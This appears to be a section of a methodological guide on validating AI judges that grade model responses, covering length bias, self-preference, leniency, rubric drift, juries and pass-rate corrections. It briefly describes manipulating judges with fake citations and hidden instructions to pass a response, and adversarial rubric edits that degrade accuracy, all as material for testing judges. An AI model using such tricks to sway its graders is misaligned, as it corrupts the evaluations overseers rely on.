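| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 falls from first to last and GPT-6 Astra rises from last to first. Other developers' models show similar effects. *MeditronFO* reports that medical training raised one model's score by 10.0 points, but the model's answers also grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. After a length adjustment, the gain was 4.6 points. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the medical model KMed-31B scores 25 on the hard subset after adjustment, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Its average answer length implies an unadjusted score of about 42, which would put it ahead of both.

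The adjustment is a reasonable defence against inflated answers, but it also penalises useful detail, because the fitted line lowers the score for added length whether the text is a necessary warning or filler. Evaluators have to choose the reference length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the median length of ten models' answers, 1,151 characters for its standardised cases. Developers who know the penalty can adjust their answer lengths to it. In *MDIA* (2026), the developers told their system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. An adjusted score is also no longer the share of criteria that the judge marked as met, so readers need the unadjusted score too.

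### Preference for its own or related models' outputs

Judges may favour text from their own model family for at least two reasons. Its style may be familiar to them, and they may miss errors that they would make themselves, as in the multiple-choice study by Kim and colleagues. Preference leakage is a less visible form of the problem. If developers trained a system on text written by the judge or a closely related model, the system may have picked up traits that the judge scores highly, even though the two have different names and owners.

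The test is to cross judges with systems. In this made-up example, judge A and system A come from one provider, and judge B and system B from another:

| | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 70% | +10 |
| Judge B | 73% | 75% | −2 |
| Adjudicated labels | 76% | 73% | +3 |

The judges' estimates of the gap differ by 12 points, and an evaluator needs the last row to tell which judge is at fault. Judge A appears to add 7 points to its relative's lead, and judge B appears to add about 5 to its own relative's. To look for preference leakage, evaluators can find out which models produced a system's training data and treat those models as the system's relatives.

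Judges don't always favor their own output. Zarei and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120b judge summaries that included its own and found no overall preference for them compared with the other three judges. But a judge can still be unable to tell whether its own output is correct. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had six open models write database queries and then judge all of them. They ran the queries on ten databases to establish which were correct. CodeLlama-34B had a Youden's J of about zero on its own queries, which means it was no better than chance at telling the correct ones from the incorrect ones. GPT-OSS-120b had a J above 0.8 on the same queries.

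### General leniency

Leniency is the most direct threat to a pass rate. One likely cause is that a response can look acceptable at a glance, but a judge has to find a specific fault to fail it. In Ullah and Serwadda's study, some judges passed nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best single judge had a J of just under 0.4 across all 492 queries.

Finding enough bad responses for a test can be difficult when the system is good. Evaluators can make some by editing responses that adjudicators passed so that each fails one criterion, for example by deleting the warning about bleeding from an answer to the warfarin question. An expert should confirm that each edited response now fails. The test also needs some real failures, since planted errors may not be typical. It helps to add a few empty responses and answers to the wrong question. If the judge passes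 those, either the judge or the code that reads its verdict has a serious fault.

### Persuasive but wrong answers

Signs of quality unrelated to a response's content can sway a judge. Lukassen and colleagues added fake citations, claims that 90% of people preferred a response, and the names of famous models, and rewrote responses in cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tones. They tested seven language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were less biased, but the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge.

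Two details of their design are worth copying. They added a neutral note that the author was a software engineer, to measure the effect of adding any note at all. They also broke the reasoning in the better answer without changing its conclusion. This should change the verdict, so a judge that keeps its verdict has probably assessed only the conclusion.

For a pass/fail judge, evaluators can take failing responses and add a fake citation, a confident tone or a claim that a specialist approved the answer. They then count how many new passes each addition produces. The test should also include a hidden instruction to pass the response.

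### Better judges are still biased

Choosing a stronger model seems like an easy way to avoid these problems. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested how far this works with eight judges: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They used 419 pairs from LLMBar, which are designed to mislead judges, 894 general pairs from PandaLM, 1,997 pairs with human votes from Chatbot Arena, and 200 technical answers with three-level labels. They also ran two models from other developers, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, for reference. The table gives the share of correct verdicts:

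| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Technical answers | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

The largest Qwen3 judge was no better than the smallest on two of the four datasets, and no judge was best on all of them. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests comparing judges of neighbouring sizes or releases. Only two differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing, both between judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points. Tests on datasets of this size could easily miss a small real improvement, so the result doesn't prove that the releases are equally good.

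More accurate judges were less biased, at least on LLMBar. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, fell from 32.0% for the smallest Qwen3 to between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax judges. A fixed string of harmless padding produced a bias rate of 54.7% for the smallest Qwen3 and about 13% for MiniMax. But MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release, still had a flip rate of 14.7%, which means that at least 7% of its verdicts were wrong.

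The gap between the judges and humans also varied by dataset. On PandaLM, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753 with the human labels, well below the human level of 0.920. On the technical answers, the best judge scored 0.620, above the human level of 0.562. A good result on a public dataset is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well on a new benchmark.

### Why correlation with human scores is not enough

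Developers often justify using a judge by reporting that its scores correlate with human scores. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, but ignores a constant difference between them. Suppose people give five responses 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and a judge gives them 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The correlation is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 7, the pass rate is 40% by the human scores and 80% by the judge's.

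Han and colleagues tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers, each of which three experts had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. Han and colleagues first selected the judges whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, which left 36. They then calculated each judge's kappa with the individual experts and compared it with the experts' average kappa with each other, 0.801. Of the 36 judges, 27 came close enough to the human level or exceeded it. GPT-4o was among the nine that did not. It had passed the first test with a correlation of 0.818, but its kappa was 0.728.

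Their data support the argument less strongly than these counts suggest. All nine judges that dropped out had correlations of 0.823 or less, and all 27 that passed had at least 0.826, so a slightly stricter correlation threshold would have selected the same judges. Han and colleagues' example of a judge with a high correlation (0.95) and a low kappa (0.45) is hypothetical. The mathematical objection still holds, because a judge could have a constant bias on the next benchmark. Evaluators still need sensitivity and specificity, since a lenient judge and a strict one can have nearly the same kappa.

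### Estimating the judge's bias and the research result together

Evaluators usually validate a judge first and compare systems afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has proposed doing both in one analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use a regression, which splits each score into contributions from several factors. For pass/fail labels it can take this form:

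log(chance of pass / chance of fail) = average + grader + system + grader–system combination

The grader term measures how lenient a grader is overall, much like rater severity in the model that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used. The system term measures how good the system is, which is the research result. The last term measures whether a grader favours a particular system. Suppose people and a judge label the same responses from two systems:

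| Grader | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 50% |
| Judge that is equally lenient to both | 75% | 67% |
| Judge that also favours A | 86% | 67% |

People pass A at odds of 1.5 (60 to 40) and B at odds of 1. The equally lenient judge doubles both odds, to 3 and 2, so the grader term fully explains its labels. The other judge doubles A's odds again, to 6. This extra doubling appears in the combination term, where the evaluator can see that part of A's lead comes from favouritism.

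Evaluators can add a term for response length, with a separate value for each grader. If length raises the judge's scores but not the human ones, the judge is probably biased towards long answers. Dubois and colleagues use Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for every term. They also suggest choosing in advance a range of effects too small to matter. If all the plausible values of the judge's effect fall inside that range, the judge is practically equivalent to the human graders. The range they mention extends to about 0.18 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn a pass rate of 80% into 83%, so comparing systems with similar pass rates requires a narrower range.

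The method can also explain low agreement. In one example, human and automated graders appeared to disagree badly, but most of the disagreement disappeared once the regression accounted for each grader's overall strictness. The graders had largely agreed about which answers were better. However, all the examples use simulated data, and UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, which explains the method for a wider audience, adds no test on real data.

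When the systems differ in quality, the combination term can suggest favouritism even if the judge treats equally good responses the same way. The judge from the second section, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, deflates pass rates above 80% and inflates lower ones, so it can look strict towards the better system and lenient towards the weaker one. Evaluators should therefore also compare the judge's verdicts on the two systems separately for responses that adjudicators passed and for those they failed.

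### What juries and debates can fix

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same judge adds little accuracy because the runs' errors are correlated. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges on LLMBar. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of five votes is right 94% of the time when the errors are independent, but their formula puts it at only about 81% when the correlation is 0.7. The real juries gained just as little. The smallest Qwen3 was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

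A jury of different models can reduce the effect of one model's biases, such as a preference for its own provider, but not the effect of errors that most members share. In Yang and colleagues' tests, mixed juries did worse than they would have if their members' errors had been independent.

Ullah and Serwadda studied a stricter rule, under which a query passes only if every judge on the panel passes it, and tried every possible panel of one to six judges. The best pairs and trios had a slightly higher J than the best single judge. Panels of four or five let few wrong queries through but rejected more correct ones, so J stayed about the same. The choice of judges mattered as much as their number, and panels with weaker models tended to rank near the bottom. Results also differed by which model had written the queries, but those differences are uncertain because five of the six models solved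 almost all the tasks and so produced few wrong queries to test the panels on.

Requiring unanimity makes sense for deciding which code to accept without human review, but it can make a pass rate worse. Consider the judge from the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and a system with a true pass rate of 80%. If the judges' errors were independent, unanimous panels of such judges would give these results:

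| Panel | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Two judges | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 75% |
| Three judges | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 70% |

The panel gets better at telling good responses from bad ones, but the pass rate goes from 4 points too high to 10 points too low.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. When the smallest Qwen3 debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software counted an unreadable first answer as a vote for answer A and replaced an unreadable later one with the previous verdict, so some of the improvement could come from a weak judge formatting its answers better in later rounds. Nobody can check this without rerunning the experiment, because the software did not save the judges'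 raw answers or record which ones it failed to read. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the result as suggestive only. Even at face value, debate did not beat the stronger judge, as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% together and GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone.

### A test plan

The plan below is for a judge that labels single responses as pass or fail, and it starts with the tests that need the fewest resources. The limits are judgement calls for an ordinary published comparison, and a safety test would need stricter ones.

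| Test | What to run | Items | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same prompts twice | 500 responses | More than 5% of verdicts change |
| Obvious failures | Empty responses and answers to the wrong question | 50 | Any of them passes |
| Order | Reference before and after the response | The same 500 | The excess could be above 5 points |
| Padding | Filler added to each response | The same 500 | The shift in the pass rate could be as large as the difference being claimed |
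| Persuasion | Fake citation, confident tone, claimed approval, hidden instruction | 100 failing responses, four versions each | Any version produces more than 5 new passes |
| Leniency | Comparison with adjudicated labels | 100 true passes and 100 true fails | Youden's J is below 0.5 |
| Own family | A second judge from an unrelated provider | All responses, plus adjudicated labels for each system | The judges disagree about which system leads and the adjudicated labels can't settle it |

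"Could be" refers to the upper end of the 95% interval. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only when the lower end is above 5 points. That rule works for accusing a judge of bias, but almost any judge would pass a small test under it. Anyone relying on a judge should instead require the upper end to be below 5 points. If 4% of 500 verdicts change after the swap and 2% change on a repeat, the excess is 2 points, give or take about 2, and the judge passes. With 200 verdicts, the same percentages put the upper end above 5 points, so the judge fails.

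The limit for J is based on how many responses an evaluator needs. At a J of 0.5, the measured gap between two systems is half the true gap, so detecting it takes about four times as many responses as with perfect labels. The leniency test needs the most labeled responses. If the true pass rate is 80%, a random sample needs about 500 responses to include 100 true fails. Drawing extra responses from those the judge failed reduces that number, provided the evaluator weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

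Averaging a judge's results over both response orders can cancel a preference for one position, and a later section explains how to correct for a judge that is equally lenient to all systems. Errors that differ between systems are much harder to correct for, because the evaluator needs enough adjudicated labels to measure them separately on each system. With 100 true fails per system and a specificity near 0.80, the margin of error on the difference in specificity is about 11 points. If 30% of each system's responses are bad, that uncertainty alone could shift the gap between their pass rates by about 3 points.

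Developers usually respond to a failed test by editing the judge's prompt and trying again. After several rounds, the prompt may work well only on the test items, so evaluators should set aside half the items and use them only once, to test the final version of the judge.

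## How rubric and prompt changes shift results

The tests in the previous section check a judge with one rubric and one prompt. Evaluators often edit both during a benchmark's lifetime, which can change the pass rate even when the tested system and the judge model stay the same.

Someone may edit the rubric's text, or change what surrounds it, such as the instructions, the worked examples, the scale or the code that reads the verdict. People or the judge may also start to read the same text differently. Rubric drift means that labellers come to apply a different standard, because of an edit or a new reading of the same words. Comparing two versions of the file will reveal an edit to the rubric or the prompt, but detecting a new reading requires relabelling old responses.

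### A harmless-looking edit

In the warfarin task, criterion (a) requires a warning about bleeding. Suppose an editor wants more informative answers and changes two words:

- Before: "The response warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding."
- After: "The response explains how ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding."

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Avoid it. With warfarin, you could bleed more easily." | Pass | Fail |
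| "Avoid it. Ibuprofen irritates the stomach and hinders clotting, so you could bleed badly." | Pass | Pass |
| "It hinders clotting, so you may bleed a bit more, but a few tablets are fine." | Fail | Pass |
| "The two don't mix well." | Fail | Fail |

The first response gives the danger but not the mechanism, and the third gives the mechanism but tells the user to go ahead. The pass rate is 50% under both versions, so it would not show that two labels have flipped or that a dangerous answer now passes.

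With a different mix of responses, the edit changes the pass rate a lot. Suppose a system answers 100 similar questions, and 30 answers resemble the first response, 40 the second, 5 the third and 25 the fourth. The edit lowers its pass rate from 70% to 45%. The pass rate of a system that explains the mechanism in every warning would not fall, so the edit could also change which system ranks higher.

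### The rubric can matter more than the judge

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, measured this effect by changing the rubric while keeping the responses fixed. The responses were 72 reports on security weaknesses in fictional cloud computing systems. Of these, 24 were correct and 48 had a planted flaw. One rubric had six hand-written checks per system, and another had twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5. A report had to meet every check to pass.

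The judge caught all the flawed reports with both rubrics, so specificity was 1. Sensitivity was 0.96 with the hand-written checks and 0.04 with the generated ones. Switching between three Claude models as the judge changed these figures by only a few points, but models from different providers may differ more.

Nearly every generated check that failed a correct report required something outside the task, such as advice on how to fix the weakness. Requiring reports to pass every check made these wrongful failures more common. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good responses, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good responses pass (0.95¹⁰), although no single check looks faulty. With another generated rubric, three rounds of rewording left the share of correct reports that passed at 5.6%, but allowing one failed check raised it to 69.4%.

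The pattern also appeared on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked whether responses were faithful to their source texts. With no checklist, the judge passed 81% of the faithful responses. With ten generic checks, it passed 41%, partly because some checks forbade the light inference needed to combine several passages into an answer. When the same ten checks formed one paragraph and the judge gave a single verdict, it passed 75%. Asgari and colleagues think a judge reading the paragraph doesn't fail an otherwise faithful response over one borderline inference.

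### Edits that look like improvements

Evaluators often ask a language model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues had Opus 5.5 review and revise the hand-written rubric over four rounds, and the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.97 to 0.06 in one run and 0.11 in another. Opus had mainly added requirements for advice on fixing the weaknesses. The researchers also tried starting from a rubric they had improved using labelled reports, which included a check for any other real weakness that the report left out. Opus deleted this check for most of the systems, once calling it "vague". Before these revisions, the judge caught every report with an unexpected omission. Afterwards, it caught 25% in one run and 8% in another.

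In a separate experiment, test cases written by a model did not expose the flaws in a rubric, because the model had written them to the same mistaken standard. The model wrote 72 test reports, each with an intended verdict, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of the verdicts in every round. But the judge still failed 94% of the correct reports in the real set. Revising the rubric once, based on 36 labelled reports, raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to more than 80%.

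Greater agreement among judges is not enough reason to accept a rubric edit, because their agreement with human experts may not improve. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, fixed their hypotheses in advance and tested whether disagreement between judges can be used to find unclear clauses without human labels. Five judges from three providers applied each rubric, and a model then rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most. On a dataset of news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement with each other by 0.07, from 0.58, on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that handles more than two labellers. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the criteria set in advance.

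Comparing the new rubric's verdicts with human labels is a better test, but it covers only the kinds of response in the sample. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, searched for rubric edits that would pass such a test but make the judge less accurate on other data. Their main judge, Qwen3-14B, chose the safer or more helpful of two responses and was scored against human preferences. The worst edit raised its accuracy on the validation data from 68.6% to 70.6% but lowered its accuracy on a second safety dataset from 82.6% to 54.7%, a loss of 27.9 percentage points. The largest loss on helpfulness was 9.5 points. The version for the machine-learning conference ICLR, *When Rubrics Backfire*, gives the same maximum. In blind comparisons, people tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals, so a careful reading would probably not have caught the problem.

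These losses came from a deliberate attack, in which the search gave the editing model correctly judged examples from the second dataset as if they were mistakes. With the same judge, random rewrites and edits meant only to improve validation results changed accuracy on the second datasets by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. An ordinary edit is therefore unlikely to lower accuracy by 28 points, but it could easily lower it by as much as the difference between two leading models.

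### How people's criteria change as they grade

Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners grade GPT-3.5-Turbo's attempts to pick out well-known people, places and organisations from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most entries were proper nouns. Another participant said of such rules, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

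Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. The participants had no settled guideline and at most 40 minutes with the tool, so experts who have piloted a rubric will probably drift less. But more time may not keep the criteria from changing again, because participants revised them in response to the outputs, and a new model can always produce a kind of response that nobody had considered.

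Drift can bias a comparison if people label one system's responses before the other's. If the graders relax a criterion after finishing the old system, they judge the new one by an easier standard, which raises its pass rate. Mixing the two systems' responses, as the section on adjudication recommends, spreads the drift over both. The pass rates will still combine two standards until someone relabels the early responses.

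Participants also tried to hide their own drift. One twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Doing this makes the labels look more reliable without making them more accurate. It is better to record a dated ruling and do a recheck, as in the adjudication procedure.

People can also stick to different readings, as the Thai bar examiners from the first section did. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) examines the answers they disputed. In one, all three examiners and three model judges flagged the same missing citation, so they agreed on the facts. Across three disputed answers, one examiner consistently took a strict reading, the other two took a generous one, and the model judges fell in between. Only a new ruling on the point the regulation left open could have settled the disagreement.

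### Judges that do not follow their rubric

A model judge that scores each response in a separate call can't gradually change its criteria as people do, although a new model version may apply the same rubric differently. A more basic problem is that the judge's verdicts may depend only loosely on the written criteria.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges' overall verdicts follow from their scores on individual criteria. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark built from 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. A regression predicting the verdict from the five scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

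These judges are old, and the test may be too harsh on them. The prompt told them to consider how much each criterion should count for the subject, so a judge could reasonably give style more weight in a poem than in a proof. A regression with the same weights for every question would treat that difference as unexplained variation. Still, an evaluator can avoid the problem by having the judge assess each criterion separately and calculating the verdict in code.

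Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversing the meaning of a criterion in 1,000 HealthBench conversations while leaving the response unchanged. The judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, kept its original verdict in 83% of cases for one system's responses and 68% for another's. Some of those verdicts may have been right, since a response that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". The reversal is a useful check if the new criterion is an exact negation, such as "does not recommend aspirin", because a response must then pass one version and fail the other.

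### Prompts, examples, scales and parsers

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared 60 judge designs, which combined ten models, three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge used reference answers to decide whether each of 600 answers to very hard exam questions was correct. More detailed prompts reduced the share of the judges' errors that were lenient (accepting a wrong answer) by 28.9 percentage points. Switching the judge model changed that share by up to 56.1 points, and reasoning effort made almost no difference.

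The effect on the pass rate is much smaller, because the judges made few errors. The longest prompt changed 2.5% of verdicts from pass to fail and 0.6% from fail to pass, lowering the pass rate by 1.9 points on average. The drop ranged from 0.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 4.0 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The error counts imply a pass-rate gap of about 6 points between the most and least lenient models. Part of the prompt's effect came from its stricter standard, which required judges to fail answers with a critical error in the reasoning.

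The choice of worked examples can have a much larger effect. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a small judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, four examples of verdicts and varied how many were passes. The judge then labelled the same 200 answers to questions about videos, of which people accepted 56.5%:

| Passes among the four examples | Judge's pass rate | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |
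|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

Examples that mostly showed answers being accepted inflated the pass rate by almost 30 points, while those that mostly showed rejections barely changed it. On the full test set, where the examples could also affect the answers, the inflation was 26.8 points compared with the other example sets, and on a second dataset it was 15.6 points. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to pass answers and that the accepting examples strengthened this tendency.

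The asymmetry is less certain than the inflation. The evidence for it comes from one skewed set in each direction and one small judge, and the accepting set also had a different mix of question types. Balanced examples did not make the judge accurate, either. With the first balanced set, it mislabelled 82 of the 200 answers, although the wrong passes and wrong fails almost cancelled out. Using equal numbers of passing and failing examples is a sensible precaution, as long as evaluators still measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

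Changing the rating scale can also shift a judge's scores. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the same models also rated the toxicity of sentences, and changing only the scale moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points on a 1–7 scale. Judges tended to overrate toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" when it was meant as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic.

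A pass mark can turn differences in how readily judges give high scores into large differences in the pass rate. When Asgari and colleagues replaced the checklist with a general score from 1 to 5 and passed only reports that scored 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. A pass mark chosen for one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

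Rewording or reordering a rubric's criteria can shift scores even if the criteria's meaning stays the same. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found larger shifts in methods that rely directly on the rubric's text than in one that first turns the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and later adjusts the scores.

The code that reads the judge's verdict matters most when many verdicts are unreadable. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports that one judge was 92.8% accurate on responses with a readable verdict. Over all 210 responses, its accuracy was 85.2% if unreadable verdicts counted as fails and 79.5% if they counted as errors. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, ChatGPT scored the same eight saved outputs under three versions of the judge, and the average scores were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. The sample is small,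 but a change in the tested system can't explain the difference because the outputs were the same each time.

### Why judges can still be reliable on average

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* is reassuring overall. Its 60 judge designs were 96.5% accurate on average and 92.7% at worst, and all 60 agreed on 429 of the 600 answers. Sentiment and toxicity ratings were off by an average of only 0.11 points on the 1–7 scale. The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high because the designs' majority verdict counted as the correct label whenever at least 90% of them agreed.

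These results are compatible with the large shifts in other studies because the tasks differ. A judge with a reference answer has a narrow decision to make, so a longer prompt doesn't change its verdicts much. The two cloud-security rubrics required different things of the same report, so even a perfect judge would have given different verdicts under each.

Verdicts on borderline cases also change more often than the average suggests. On the 47 answers where the 60 designs disagreed most, changing the prompt length flipped 17.5% of verdicts, compared with 2.5% overall. The researchers selected those answers for disagreement, so they were bound to flip more often, but a benchmark of medical or legal advice may contain many more like them. If half of its responses were equally ambiguous, the same change would flip about 9% of all verdicts. If most of those flips went in the same direction,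 the pass rate would move by several percentage points.

### Rules for changing a rubric

Evaluators should settle the rubric on development responses outside the test set. These should come from several systems and resemble the responses the benchmark will contain, because the edits that Ding and colleagues found caused harm on data outside the validation set. The development set also needs adjudicated labels and enough good responses. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, one rubric passed only 5.6% of correct reports, yet it would have had 89% accuracy on a set in which 90% of the reports were flawed. Evaluators can detect this problem by checking sensitivity and specificity.

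If the rubric is a checklist, evaluators can also measure what each check contributes. Asgari and colleagues divide each failed response equally among the checks that failed it. If three checks fail a bad response, each gets a third of the credit, and if one check alone fails a good response, it gets all the blame. This equal split is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a shared result among its contributors. Two rules follow:

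- Keep a check if it is the only one that catches some bad response.
- Reject a new check if it fails good responses.

A check for a rare fault may earn no credit because the development set has no example of that fault. For this reason, the most reliable procedure in the study also prevented the reviewing model from changing checks that came from people or labelled data. This procedure kept nine of ten revision series within 5 points of their starting quality. Models can suggest changes, but a person should approve any that add or tighten a requirement.

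Evaluators should freeze the rubric before they see any system's pass rate on the test. Otherwise they may keep editing it until their preferred system wins. They should give the frozen rubric a version number that also covers the rulings, pass rule, prompt, examples, scale and parser. Even a corrected typo should get a new number, because it could change a verdict.

Each proposed change needs a log entry with the reason and the labels that flipped in each direction. For the warfarin edit, it could read:

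> Version 1.1 changed "warns that" to "explains how" to encourage more informative answers. On 100 development responses, the change produced 30 new fails and 5 new passes. It was rejected because the pharmacists consider all five new passes dangerous.

After accepting a change, evaluators should rescore every system's stored responses with the new version. Suppose the editor had adopted version 1.1 and used it only for a new system, which scored 60%. The new system would look 10 points worse than the old one, whose published score was 70%. Rescored with version 1.1, the old system gets 45%, which puts the new one 15 points ahead. If the old responses no longer exist, evaluators should report the new version's results as a separate series, because its pass rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

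A change to the parser takes less work if evaluators have saved the judge's full output, since they only need to run the new code on it. A change to the rubric takes more work because adjudicators also have to recheck the human labels it could affect, as they do after any new ruling. Otherwise, evaluators would be comparing the judge's labels under the new rubric with human labels made under the old one.

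## How to correct a judge's pass rate with human labels

If evaluators know how often a judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails responses, they can estimate the true pass rate from the judge's. They measure these error rates on a calibration sample, a set of responses that both the judge and human adjudicators have labelled. The corrected rate has a wider margin of error than the raw one, and sometimes it is no more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

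### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

A judge's reported rate equals (1 − specificity) + J × true rate, as an earlier section showed. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges.

Suppose a judge passes 65% of 1,000 responses. In a separate calibration sample of 200, adjudicators pass 120 responses and fail 80. The judge passes 114 of the 120 and fails 64 of the 80, so its sensitivity is 0.95, its specificity is 0.80 and J is 0.75. The corrected estimate of the pass rate is (0.65 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75 = 60%.

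All three numbers in the formula come from samples, and each adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as the sum of three terms divided by J²:

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rate, from 1,000 judge labels | 0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000 | 0.000228 | 33% |
| Specificity, from 80 true fails | 0.40² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 80 | 0.000320 | 46% |
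| Sensitivity, from 120 true passes | 0.60² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 120 | 0.000143 | 21% |

The terms add up to 0.00069. Dividing by J², or 0.75², gives 0.00123, which has a square root of 0.035. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 6.9 percentage points. The usual margin for the raw 65% is misleading because it uses only the first term and omits the division by J², which gives 3.0 points.

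Labelling more responses with the judge shrinks only the first term. With unlimited judge labels, the margin would still be 5.6 points, and only more human labels could reduce it further.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues add roughly one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate. In this example, the adjusted interval runs from 53% to 67%, almost the same as without the adjustment. In their simulations, which used a weaker judge and 200 calibration labels, the adjusted intervals contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time at every true rate they tried.

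### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human pass rate and uses the judge to adjust it. The version called PPI++ works like this:

1. Draw 200 of the system's responses at random and have experts adjudicate them. They pass 60%.
2. Have the judge label those 200 responses and 1,000 others from the same system.
3. Compare the judge's pass rates on the two sets. If it passes more of the 200, they were probably an easier draw than usual.
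4. Adjust the human pass rate by part of the difference.

As a formula:

estimate = human rate on the 200 + λ × (judge's rate on the 1,000 − judge's rate on the 200)

In the example, the judge passes 65% of both sets, so the estimate stays at 60%. If the experts had passed 63% of the 200 and the judge 67%, the estimate would be 63% − 0.66 × 2 points, or about 61.7%.

The 0.66 is λ, the weight given to the judge's verdicts. For pass/fail labels, the best value depends on how well those verdicts predict whether a response is good. Here 88% of the responses that the judge passes are good (114 of 130), compared with 9% of those it fails (6 of 70). The difference is 0.79, and multiplying it by the share of responses that only the judge labeled (1,000 of 1,200) gives 0.66. If a judge guesses at random, the difference is zero and so λ is too, which makes the estimate the human pass rate.

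| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | 65% | ±3.0, but around the wrong value |
| Rogan-Gladen | 60% | ±6.9 |
| 200 human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 |
| PPI (λ fixed at 1) | 60% | ±5.4 |
| PPI++ | 60% | ±4.8 |

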